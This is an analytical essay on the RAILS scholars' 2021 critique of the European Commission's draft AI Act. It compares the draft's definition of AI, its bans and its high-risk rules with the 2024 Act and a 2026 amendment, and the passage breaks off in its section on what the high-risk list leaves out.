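# The RAILS scholars' critical assessment of the EU's 2021 draft AI Act

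## The 2021 draft and the scholars who assessed it

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, presented a first version ("the draft") on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a revised version ("the 2024 Act") in 2024. Less than six months after the draft, five legal scholars from the Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS) published a 15-page critique of it, *The European Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. Ebers, Hoch and colleagues (2021) call the draft "generally well designed" and consider its risk-based approach the most practical one.

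The RAILS scholars have two main complaints. They argue that the draft defined AI so broadly that it risked overregulating harmless software, and that its reliance on companies to check their own high-risk systems risked underregulation. These complaints are compatible, since a law can cover too many programs and still check the high-risk ones too loosely.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission had started work in 2018 with a group of 52 experts. It published a policy paper in February 2020 and received 1,215 responses to the public consultation that followed. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which introduces the draft, describes the options officials compared, which ranged from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system regardless of risk. They chose binding requirements for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the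 rest. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the supporting impact assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020, then approved a heavily revised version in March 2021.

On the web page that announced the draft, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), officials counted four levels of risk. (In the memorandum they counted three, treating the bottom two as one.)

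| Level | Treatment under the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Ban | A public authority scores people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour, then treats them worse in an unrelated setting |
| High risk | Permission to sell and use, if the system meets a set of legal requirements | Software that ranks job applications |
| Limited risk | Duty to inform people | A chatbot that could pass for a human |
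| Minimal risk | No new duties | A spam filter |

A system's level depends much more on its purpose than on the technique behind it. A program that sorts text could be in the bottom row as a spam filter and in the second row as a recruitment tool. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as certain medical devices, lifts and machines. The second is to have a use listed under one of eight areas, which include education, employment, policing and border control. Lawyers call the systems on that list "stand-alone" because no existing product law covers them. The distinction affects who checks a system and, in the law as adopted, when the duties begin.

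### The product-safety model

The Commission based its rules for high-risk systems on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's template for safety rules on goods such as toys and machinery. Under it, legislators write broad goals into law, standards bodies work out the technical detail, manufacturers declare that their products comply, and national authorities police the market.

Under the 2021 draft, a company that develops software to rank CVs and sells it to employers under its own name is a provider. An employer who uses the software is a user, which the 2024 Act calls a "deployer". The job applicant is neither, although the ranking affects the applicant most.

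The draft lists screening job applications as a high-risk use, so the provider must meet the essential requirements, the broadly worded legal duties for high-risk systems. It must manage risks throughout the software's life, examine the training data for possible biases, write technical documentation before the first sale, and build in automatic record-keeping. It must give employers instructions that state how accurate the system is and where it is likely to fail, and a recruiter must be able to disregard or override a ranking. The software must also reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the draft sets no figure for a CV ranker and no test for deciding when a ranking is biased.

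Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may choose another technical solution, but they must then demonstrate compliance without that presumption. Where standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", and a provider who departs from these must show that its alternative is at least equivalent.

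Before selling the software, the provider needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the essential requirements. For a CV ranker the provider carries out this check itself, under a procedure with the legal name "internal control":

1. It verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written policies and procedures for complying with the law, meets the draft's rules.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the software satisfies the essential requirements.
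3. It verifies that the design process, and the plan for monitoring the software after sale, match the documentation.

A notified body is an outside organisation that a state has authorised to assess products. Under the 2021 draft, the only stand-alone AI systems that could need one were those for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. No outsider would take part in assessing the others. If a medical device already needed a notified body's approval, the AI requirements would be examined in the same procedure.

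If the system passes the check, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep available to the authorities for ten years. The provider also registers the system in a public EU database and attaches the CE mark, familiar from toys and electrical goods. If software has no physical packaging, the mark can go on the accompanying documents. A CE-marked system can then circulate throughout the EU, and member states may not put unjustified obstacles in its way.

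After the sale, the provider must collect data on how the ranker performs in practice and report any serious incident, or any malfunction that breaches fundamental-rights law, within 15 days. A substantial modification of the software requires a new conformity assessment. Each member state's market surveillance authority can investigate a system and order the provider to withdraw or recall it.

This model also shaped the draft's legal basis. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures that help the single market to work. The Commission reasoned that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and that differing national laws would hamper trade. It added Article 16, on data protection, as the basis for the limits on police use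 of biometric identification.

Ebers and colleagues doubt that these two articles are a sufficient legal basis for the draft. They ask how a ban on social scoring by public authorities removes any barrier to trade, and they cite the EU Court of Justice's tobacco advertising rulings on the limits of Article 114. In their view, Article 16 does not obviously help either, because the bans mainly protect other rights and democratic values. The objection is serious, though Article 114 is the only treaty provision that Parliament and Council named when they amended the law in 2026.

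Their related complaint that the draft leaves unclear whether member states may adopt stricter rules is less convincing. In the first recital, one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law, the Commission wrote that the regulation would stop member states from restricting AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". The scholars do not discuss that passage, though they could fairly reply that such an important rule belongs in a binding article.

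### The authors, their method and their sources

Martin Ebers, the corresponding author, lists his affiliation as RAILS, at its Berlin address. Veronica Hoch and Frank Rosenkranz were in the law faculty at Ruhr University Bochum, Björn Steinrötter was in the law faculty at the University of Potsdam, and Hannah Ruschemeier was at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies. The five scholars report no outside funding or conflicts of interest.

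Ebers and colleagues submitted the paper on 15 September 2021 to *J*, an MDPI journal, for a special issue on AI's impact on law. The journal accepted it on 28 September, one day after receiving a revised version, and published it on 8 October. Thirteen days from submission to acceptance is very quick for an academic journal. Ebers and colleagues call it a position paper and a "preliminary assessment", which they hoped would contribute to further discussion.

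The scholars go through the draft's provisions in turn, ask what each one covers, compare it with other EU law such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and usually propose a change. They offer no empirical data of their own, such as a survey of companies, a trial of a conformity assessment, or an estimate of how many programs the draft's definition of AI would cover. Readers can check their claims about wording against the draft, but their predictions of overregulation and underregulation rest on legal argument and a few examples from other fields.

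At least one of the scholars' claims about the draft's wording is incorrect. They list a system's intended purpose among the facts missing from the planned EU database, but a description of that purpose is the fifth item on the draft's list of what providers must register. They also support their praise with less argument than their criticism. Their sentence welcoming the risk-based approach repeats the Commission's own description of it almost word for word.

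Companies would have welcomed the recommendations to allow more than 15 days for reporting incidents and to drop the authorities' right to full access to training data. Civil-rights groups would have found more to like in the calls for a general ban on biometric identification in public spaces and for a duty to explain AI-based decisions to the people they affect. The authors describe the absence of individual rights as "arguably one of the most crucial points" in the body of the paper, but leave it out of their conclusions.

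Much of the critique builds on three responses to the draft from earlier in 2021. The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, supplied several points on manipulation and social scoring, including that an authority might escape the scoring ban by claiming that the score had not determined its decision. The RAILS scholars also drew on *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, by Smuha and six co-authors, for the concern that academics who publish a model could count as providers. They cite the same work in support of banning systems that use biometric data to sort people by traits such as ethnicity.

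The third response was a joint opinion by the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection authorities. The scholars draw on it in proposing that users should assess the impact of the systems they operate and that national data protection authorities should supervise the law. They also draw on it in arguing that the Commission would dominate the new European Artificial Intelligence Board, an advisory body of national regulators. Unlike the authorities, the scholars consider the draft clear enough to serve as a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, which a provider may need to detect bias.

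The paper is therefore partly a summary of the early legal debate. Its own influence is hard to judge. EconPapers, an index of economics literature, listed one citation of it in March 2025, but such an index misses most legal scholarship, so the count doesn't measure how widely lawyers or officials read the paper. RAILS announced the paper on its website in a two-sentence notice.

### From the draft to the amended law

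The 2024 Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to begin in stages, the last of them on 2 August 2027. On 16 June 2026 Parliament approved an amendment that changed this schedule, and the Council followed on 29 June. In the opening recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI ("the 2026 amendment"), the European Parliament and Council explain that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the harmonised standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment.

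The amendment took effect three days after its publication, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the listed stand-alone uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site about the law. A provider of software that ranks CVs therefore has until December 2027 to comply.

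| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission presents the draft |
| 8 October 2021 | The RAILS scholars publish their critique |
| 13 June 2024 | Date of the 2024 Act, in force from 1 August 2024 |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council sign the 2026 amendment |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes the amendment |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the listed stand-alone uses, such as recruitment software |
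| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

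## What the law should count as AI, and whom it should cover

The draft applies only to programs that count as an "AI system", so the reach of the whole law depends on that term. Article 3(1) of the draft, the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), defines an AI system as software "developed with one or more of the techniques" in Annex I that can pursue goals set by people and "generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Annex I lists three groups of techniques:

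- Machine learning, in which a program works out from data how to do its task.
- Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which a program draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have written down. They include expert systems, such as early programs for medical diagnosis.
- Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which revises probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

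The Commission reserved the power to add similar techniques as technology changed.

### The argument for a narrower definition

Ebers and colleagues object to this breadth. Their argument has four steps:

1. The definition covers "almost every computer program".
2. The duties for high-risk systems respond to problems typical of machine learning: opacity, complexity, dependence on data and autonomous behaviour.
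3. Simple rule-based programs have these problems only in part, or not at all.
4. The duties therefore go further than necessary for some software.

It is hard to dispute that the draft's definition of AI covers virtually all algorithms. *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion. It considers whether the title of Annex I, which refers to "artificial intelligence techniques", might narrow the definition to the kinds of logic and statistics used in AI. But the draft defines AI by referring to the list in that annex, so this reasoning is circular.

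However, a broad definition by itself puts little burden on a company. A spam filter is an AI system under the draft, but its provider has no new duties. Haataja and Bryson (2022), in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, cite the Commission's estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Overregulation in the RAILS scholars' sense can therefore occur only where a simple program has a high-risk use, and they don't give an example of such a program.

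The RAILS scholars took the second step from the Commission's own reasoning but narrowed it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) attributes opacity and the other problems to AI in general. The scholars attribute them to machine learning in particular, which is a reasonable reading of the technology.

The scholars concede that a wide definition may be justified for the practices that the draft bans outright, such as social scoring by public authorities, because a citizen is no better off if hand-written rules produced the score. This suggests using two definitions, a wide one for the bans and a narrower one for the high-risk duties, but the scholars never propose that. They conclude only that the definition needs improvement, and they offer no replacement wording.

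### Harm from simple rules

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government ended in 2019, is a good test of the third step. It used a simple formula to look for overpaid welfare benefits, spreading a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and comparing the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they rightly claimed benefits. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and a royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

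Robodebt's formula needed no machine learning, and any programmer could have read it, but most people who received debt notices could not see how the government had calculated the debt. Some of the draft's high-risk duties would have been relevant, including those on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Its rules on training data would not, but they applied only to systems that train models with data. The duties were therefore less tied to machine learning than the scholars' argument assumes. The scholars could still reply that Robodebt's main fault was breaking welfare law, and that better administrative law was the right remedy.

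Smuha and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to the RAILS scholars. They write that when safety or fundamental rights are at stake, it matters little whether a system learns or executes fixed rules. Their example is police software that detects deepfakes. It might use deep learning or cryptographic authentication, but an error could harm a suspect either way.

They consider two solutions. The first is to cover all software with a listed use and rename the law the "Algorithms Act" or "Software Act". The second is to cover only machine learning, which would be easier to define. They reject the second because it would leave out too many systems that affect people's rights, and call the first reasonable without formally recommending it. They also accept that different techniques may need different risk assessments, which is close to the RAILS scholars' point about proportionate duties.

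Haataja and Bryson argue that if the law covers only named techniques, companies have a reason to switch to obscure ones, even when established and transparent methods are available. They would define AI by its applications and treat Annex I as a list of examples.

Schuett (2021), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, would drop the term "AI" from the scope of such laws because he thinks existing definitions fail the most important requirements for a legal definition. He proposes that legislators instead define the main sources of the risks they want to reduce: particular techniques (such as reinforcement learning), applications (such as facial recognition) and capabilities (such as physical interaction with the environment). The draft partly did this, since its high-risk list consists of applications. But a program had to meet the definition of AI first, and that test can determine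 whether the law covers a benefits calculator or a credit-scoring program at all.

### Three programs under the draft and the 2024 Act

Parliament and Council removed the draft's Annex I. Article 3(1) of the 2024 Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It may keep learning after release, but need not. Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. This is close to what the RAILS scholars wanted, as they had objected that many people associate AI mainly with machine learning and not with such automation.

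The new wording depends heavily on the verb "infers". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count machine learning and reasoning from encoded knowledge as inference, but not ordinary database queries, sales dashboards or forecasts that only repeat a past average. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the verb's meaning.

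The table applies these texts to three programs, each with a use on the high-risk list. The third column extends the RAILS scholars' reasoning to cases they did not discuss.

| Program | 2021 draft | The scholars' reasoning | 2024 Act with the 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits calculator with hand-written rules | Probably AI, so high-risk | Too simple for the full duties | Not AI if it only executes fixed rules |
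| Credit score from a statistical formula | AI, so high-risk | Unclear: it depends on data but is easy to inspect | Disputed |
| CV ranker that learned from past hiring decisions | AI, so high-risk | High-risk duties are appropriate | AI, so normally high-risk |

The CV ranker is easy to classify, but the result for the benefits calculator depends on how its programmers organised the rules. The 2024 Act does not cover a program that multiplies the number of children by a fixed allowance, but it does cover an expert system that combines hundreds of encoded rules to reach a conclusion about a claimant, even though people wrote those rules too. The European Commission does not apply this distinction consistently. Its guidelines describe early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, but refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" a few pages later. They also list search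 methods among AI techniques but exclude a classical chess program that searches through possible moves.

The credit score has caused the most trouble. Many lenders use logistic regression, a statistical method that dates from long before modern machine learning. It adds up an applicant's characteristics, such as income (x₁) and existing debt (x₂), each multiplied by a weight, and converts the total into a probability of default:

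p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

A computer estimates the weights (b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on) from past loans. The method therefore learns from data, but a bank employee can see from the weights how much each characteristic counts.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that the guidelines were delayed by a dispute between Commission departments over whether the law should cover this technique. Both the version published in February 2025 and the one formally adopted in July exclude systems used to improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that these systems do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this.

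It isn't clear that this passage exempts credit scores. Read literally, it covers software that makes regression run faster, which a program that scores loan applicants doesn't do. The same guidelines classify fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as AI, and a credit score trained on labelled repayments looks very similar. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties insists in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression is within the legal definition. That seems the better reading of the law itself, which doesn't exempt a learning method for being old or simple.

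Insurers and lenders commonly use these methods for underwriting and consumer credit. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) predicted that an exclusion would take many systems out of the high-risk rules, but warned that courts and market surveillance authorities might not follow the guidelines. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), further guidelines that the Commission drafted in 2026 on high-risk uses treat assessing "creditworthiness" and establishing a "credit score" as separate uses, a distinction that matters only for programs that count as AI.

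If old methods are exempt, the incentive that worries Haataja and Bryson partly reverses, because a bank has a reason to keep a simple formula that its staff can explain. Its customers would then lose the protection that came with the high-risk label.

The first cases about the 2024 Act to reach the EU Court of Justice raise similar questions. In one, a Bulgarian mobile phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that its automatic billing was subject to the Act's right to an explanation. The Sofia court referred 17 questions, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). In the other case, EU Law Radar reports, a court-appointed expert used a program with automated outcomes to prepare a report, and the same court asks whether that program is a high-risk AI system. Both cases were still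 pending in late May 2026, when Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) argued that neither could yet succeed under the provision they invoke. Billing software that only applies a tariff is also the kind of program that recital 12 excludes.

### Components, research and open-source software

Even with a clear definition of AI, it may still be unclear who has to comply. For example, a company that sells software for ranking CVs may have bought the component that extracts job titles from documents. Ebers and colleagues asked whether such a component would have to meet the law's requirements separately, and who would be responsible if it failed.

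Article 25 of the 2024 Act makes the provider of a finished high-risk system responsible for the whole system. Suppliers must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. Those who publish their components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A provider that builds on open-source code may therefore have to investigate that code without its developers' help.

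The scholars objected that the draft contained no exemption for research. It defined a provider as anyone who develops a system with a view to placing it on the market or putting it into service, even free of charge, and "putting into service" included supplying a system for one's own use. A university team that published a model with an industry partner might have counted as a provider. The draft's recital on manipulation mentioned an exception for legitimate research, but Smuha and colleagues noted that none of the articles repeated it. They also saw a danger that, with an exemption, a company could test a risky system on the public and call it research.

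Article 2 of the 2024 Act addresses both concerns. It exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The article doesn't distinguish universities from corporate laboratories, although Smuha and colleagues had asked for that distinction because company researchers often lack an established ethics review.

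The RAILS scholars feared that the draft would treat every release of open-source software as a market launch and require a conformity assessment for it. The draft required that assessment only for high-risk systems, so they overstated the danger. The 2024 Act now exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or have transparency duties (as chatbots do). Most of the systems it exempts had hardly any duties anyway, and an open-source CV ranker offered to employers is still covered because it is high-risk.

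### General-use AI and AI as a service

A general-use system can serve many purposes, including some its developer never planned. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the RAILS scholars pointed out that someone might build such a system into a high-risk product while its original developer had little or no influence over compliance. They asked the Commission to clarify the developer's responsibilities. This looks like the most far-sighted of their requests about scope.

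The RAILS scholars read the draft less carefully when they wrote that it presumed a system's developer would also deploy it in a high-risk application. Under the draft, a company that sold a CV ranker under its own name could be the provider even if another firm had written the underlying model. But that company would need information that only the other firm had, and the draft gave it no clear right to obtain it.

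Under Article 25 of the 2024 Act, anyone who makes a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider. The original provider must then cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

The second answer is a new chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' systems. Their providers must write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model's capabilities are serious enough for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must also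 assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks.

A customer of AI as a service, such as a recruitment agency that rents a CV ranker over the internet, may never see the system's code. The scholars considered it unclear whether such a customer was a provider or a user, and warned that a customer classed as a provider could not meet duties that require technical knowledge.

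The draft was clearer than they suggest. Under Article 28, a customer took over the provider's duties if it put its own name on a high-risk system, changed the system's purpose or substantially modified it. An agency that only subscribed to a system was a user. The 2024 Act keeps these rules and has no separate category for online services. An agency that rents a finished ranker is therefore a deployer. If it builds its own ranker on a rented general-purpose model, it becomes a provider and must rely on documentation from the model's developer.

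### Systems made in the EU for use elsewhere

The draft covered foreign providers that sold AI systems in the EU, and foreign companies whose systems produced output for use there. Ebers and colleagues welcomed this reach but asked for one clarification. The phrase "users of AI systems located within the Union" could refer to the location of the user or of the system, and a company can easily move a cloud service abroad. Article 2 of the 2024 Act refers to deployers that "have their place of establishment or are located within the Union", which settles the point as the scholars wanted.

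The RAILS scholars were more troubled by exports, because a company could develop a system in the EU, even one the draft banned there, and sell it only to customers abroad. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the ban on manipulative systems as covering sales to oppressive regimes. The draft's definitions support the RAILS scholars' reading, because "placing on the market" meant the first supply of a system on the Union market.

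The scholars called the draft's failure to cover systems never used in the EU a serious ethical concern, but they also defended it. The law rested mainly on the EU's power over its single market, and they could not see how covering those systems would help that market. The 2024 Act keeps the same definition, so the gap remains.

### National rules and the limits of EU power

A single-market law can set minimum standards that member states may exceed (minimum harmonisation), or it can also prevent them from adopting stricter rules (full harmonisation). The RAILS scholars asked, for example, whether the draft would still let a state ban social scoring by private companies or additional biometric systems.

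A broad definition of AI makes it more important whether the law fully harmonises the rules for AI systems. If it does, it limits what states can do even about programs on which the EU imposes no duties. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the draft could block legitimate national AI policy in this way. The RAILS scholars discussed the definition and the room for national rules separately and missed the connection. This connection supports their case for a narrower definition better than the worry about overregulation does, and it should also appeal to people who want stricter rules.

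Parliament and Council chose full harmonisation with exceptions. Under Recital 1 of the 2024 Act, member states still may not restrict AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it, and some articles now do. States may adopt stricter laws on the use of remote biometric identification, and rules more favourable to workers whose employers use AI. The legislators also extended the EU ban on social scoring to companies, so states do not need to act on private scoring themselves. For most other uses, a government that wants stricter rules has to show that they restrict something other than AI systems as such.

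The scholars draw on two rulings about tobacco to question whether the EU had the power to adopt the bans. In the first, from 2000, the EU Court of Justice annulled a directive that prohibited nearly all tobacco advertising. The judges held that the single-market provision, now Article 114, gives the EU no general power to regulate the market. A measure must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition, and banning advertisements on items such as ashtrays and parasols did neither.

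The second ruling weakens the scholars' case. In 2016 the Court rejected Poland's challenge to an EU ban on menthol cigarettes because national rules on flavoured tobacco already differed and were likely to diverge further. A ban can therefore rest on Article 114 if it replaces conflicting national laws. The scholars cite both judgments to support their doubts but do not mention that the EU won the second case.

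By that standard, the draft's ban on social scoring is defensible. It prohibited selling scoring systems as well as using them, and a software company would face a divided market if only some states allowed their authorities to buy such systems. The ban on real-time facial recognition by police meets the standard less well because it covered only use. For that ban, the Commission relied on Article 16, which concerns data protection and is a more natural basis for rules about people's faces than the scholars acknowledge. Their strongest point is about the ban's procedural rules, such as prior approval by a judge, which member states normally set in their own police law.

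The adopted law kept both articles as its legal basis (European Union, 2024). Member states could ask the Court to annul it directly only until autumn 2024, so a challenge to that basis would now most likely come through a national court's referral.

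## Which uses to ban and which to treat as high-risk

Article 5 of the draft banned four practices: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places. Ebers and colleagues approve of such bans but see many loopholes in them.

The Commission wanted a short list of bans. In *AI Act proposal*, a Commission slide presentation to national governments, Gross (2021) says the bans were "deliberately narrow" so that they would not hinder innovation. Parliament and Council then doubled their number. The Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list eight in the 2024 Act, all in force since February 2025. A year later, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI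 Act*.

### Manipulation

The draft banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to "materially distort" someone's behaviour in a way that "causes or is likely to cause" physical or psychological harm. A separate ban covered systems that distort behaviour in the same harmful way by exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, and it applied even if the person noticed.

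The RAILS scholars object that the draft defines neither a subliminal technique nor material distortion. Many ordinary design features influence people without their noticing, so a developer could not easily tell which ones the ban covered. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2*, another critique of the draft, found that the ban applied to only a very narrow set of practices.

The scholars add that the ban covers only practices that "directly intend to harm other people". This misreads the draft, which required an intention to distort behaviour but only a likelihood of harm. The scholars describe the harm test correctly in their next paragraph. Gross confirms that the motive could be commercial, giving the example of a video game that adapts to players' behaviour to keep them playing until they suffer sleep deprivation and anxiety.

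Their criticism is stronger on other kinds of harm. A system that manipulates people into unwanted purchases costs them money, but the draft's ban did not cover financial harm, and such a system was not automatically high-risk either. The scholars think a general ban on these sales techniques would go too far, and note that EU consumer law already prohibits some of them. They ask for clearer terms and more attention to collective harms, which are hard to prove in private lawsuits.

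The 2024 Act partly does this. It adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to subliminal ones, and it covers systems that distort behaviour even if that was not their objective. "Significant harm" replaces physical or psychological harm, and recital 29 mentions financial interests. The law also protects people whose social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. However, in *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, Hannah Ruschemeier (one of the five RAILS scholars) and Bareis doubt that an overpriced purchase, such as one a child makes inside a game, would count as significant harm.

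### Social scoring

The draft banned public authorities, and those acting "on their behalf", from using AI to rate people's trustworthiness over time. The ban applied only if the score led to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the person's behaviour. One of Gross's examples is a benefits office that suspects people of housing fraud because they use little water.

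The RAILS scholars criticise the ban for omitting companies, whose scores can affect access to credit or housing. They also find it unclear when a company acts on an authority's behalf, and when a score "leads to" a decision. Gross's slides give partial answers that do not bind a court: the ban could cover a company that performs a public task, and the score need not be the only cause of the treatment.

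The 2024 Act extended the ban to companies, as a compromise text from the Council of the EU had also done, but this may change little in practice. Ruschemeier and Bareis point out that companies score people almost everywhere, from insurance to lending, and that the ban applies only if someone can show that the resulting treatment is unjustified or unrelated to where the data came from. A bank that bases a loan decision on income and repayment history is unlikely to violate it.

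### Biometric systems

The scholars distinguish three techniques, which the draft treated very differently.

| Technique | 2021 draft | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Remote identification: finds out who someone is, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database | Ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions; other uses high-risk | Same ban, with mostly narrower exceptions; other uses high-risk |
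| Categorisation: assigns people to groups, such as by age or ethnic origin | Duty to inform people | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation; high-risk for other sensitive traits |
| Emotion recognition: infers feelings from faces, gestures or speech | Duty to inform people; high-risk for police | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |

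Under the draft, police could still use live identification to search for victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious offences (those on the European Arrest Warrant list with a maximum sentence of at least three years). The scholars expect everyday police work to meet these exceptions regularly. That is plausible when police are looking for suspects, because the test is the maximum sentence rather than the likely sentence. But police would also have needed a national law that permitted the use, and a judge or independent authority would have had to approve it, normally in advance.

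The scholars call for a general ban on biometric identification in public spaces, covering companies as well as police and recorded footage as well as live video. They argue that companies pursue private interests and that people who expect to be recognised may hesitate to exercise their rights, for example by joining a protest.

Their proposal would have banned two uses that Gross lists as outside the draft's ban. One is analysing footage to identify offenders after the G20 summit in Hamburg. The other is the Danish football club Brøndby IF's use of live facial recognition to keep banned supporters out of its stadium. The stadium example weakens the scholars' claim that a ban on companies is even more important than one on police. The GDPR already prohibits biometric identification by companies in principle, and the club accepted several safeguards to get the Danish data protection authority's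 approval. A separate data protection law covers police and permits such identification where national law authorises it and safeguards exist.

Parliament and Council did not adopt the general ban. They raised the threshold for suspects to offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years and wrote a new list of offences. They also banned the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. Ruschemeier and Bareis describe this as a reaction to companies such as Clearview, whose database held 10 billion pictures in 2021. They still consider the ban on police use "very narrow", but their source is the 2021 critique, which assessed the draft's looser exceptions.

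The scholars wanted to ban systems that categorise people by any characteristic on which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination. Those characteristics include sex and age, which the 2024 ban omits.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered content that falsely appears genuine. The RAILS scholars note that the draft's ban on manipulation would rarely apply to deepfakes, because the ban required physical or psychological harm and deepfakes usually damage reputations or spread false news. The draft required only disclosure that the content was artificial. The scholars observe that the Commission did not follow calls for a general ban on deepfakes, but they do not clearly join those calls.

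The law now bans two of the most harmful uses of AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the 2026 amendment prohibits using AI to make child sexual abuse material, or to make intimate or sexually explicit content that shows identifiable people without their consent. The second ban targets "nudification" apps. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

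The law still relies on disclosure for most other deepfakes. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The difference in treatment makes sense because a label can help a voter recognise a fake speech, but it does little for the person in a fake nude image, who suffers even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### Extending the lists

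Article 7 of the draft let the Commission add uses to the high-risk list by delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself but Parliament or Council can block. The Commission could not add bans this way. The RAILS scholars considered giving it that power, since some harms become visible only after people start using a system, but decided that the consequences of a total ban were too far-reaching. The 2026 bans suggest that the ordinary legislative process can be fast enough. Parliament and Council signed the amendment less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, although they were hurrying to postpone the high-risk duties before those took effect.

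The scholars wanted the Commission to have more freedom over the high-risk list. They argued that it should be able to add whole new areas after transparent risk assessments and public consultation. The 2024 Act lets the Commission add, change and remove uses, but only within the eight existing areas.

They also ask for "a more granular classification of risk", without suggesting how many classes there should be or how to separate them. The 2024 Act adds one distinction in Article 6(3), under which a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only detects duplicate files. The provider makes this judgement and must document it. Ruschemeier and Bareis expect some developers to deliberately misclassify their systems. Finer classes would give them more opportunities to do so. The RAILS scholars do not address this problem, although they criticise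 self-assessment elsewhere.

### What the high-risk list leaves out

The scholars say the draft's list omits insurance pricing, housing, health software that is not a medical device, and policing software that predicts crime by area.

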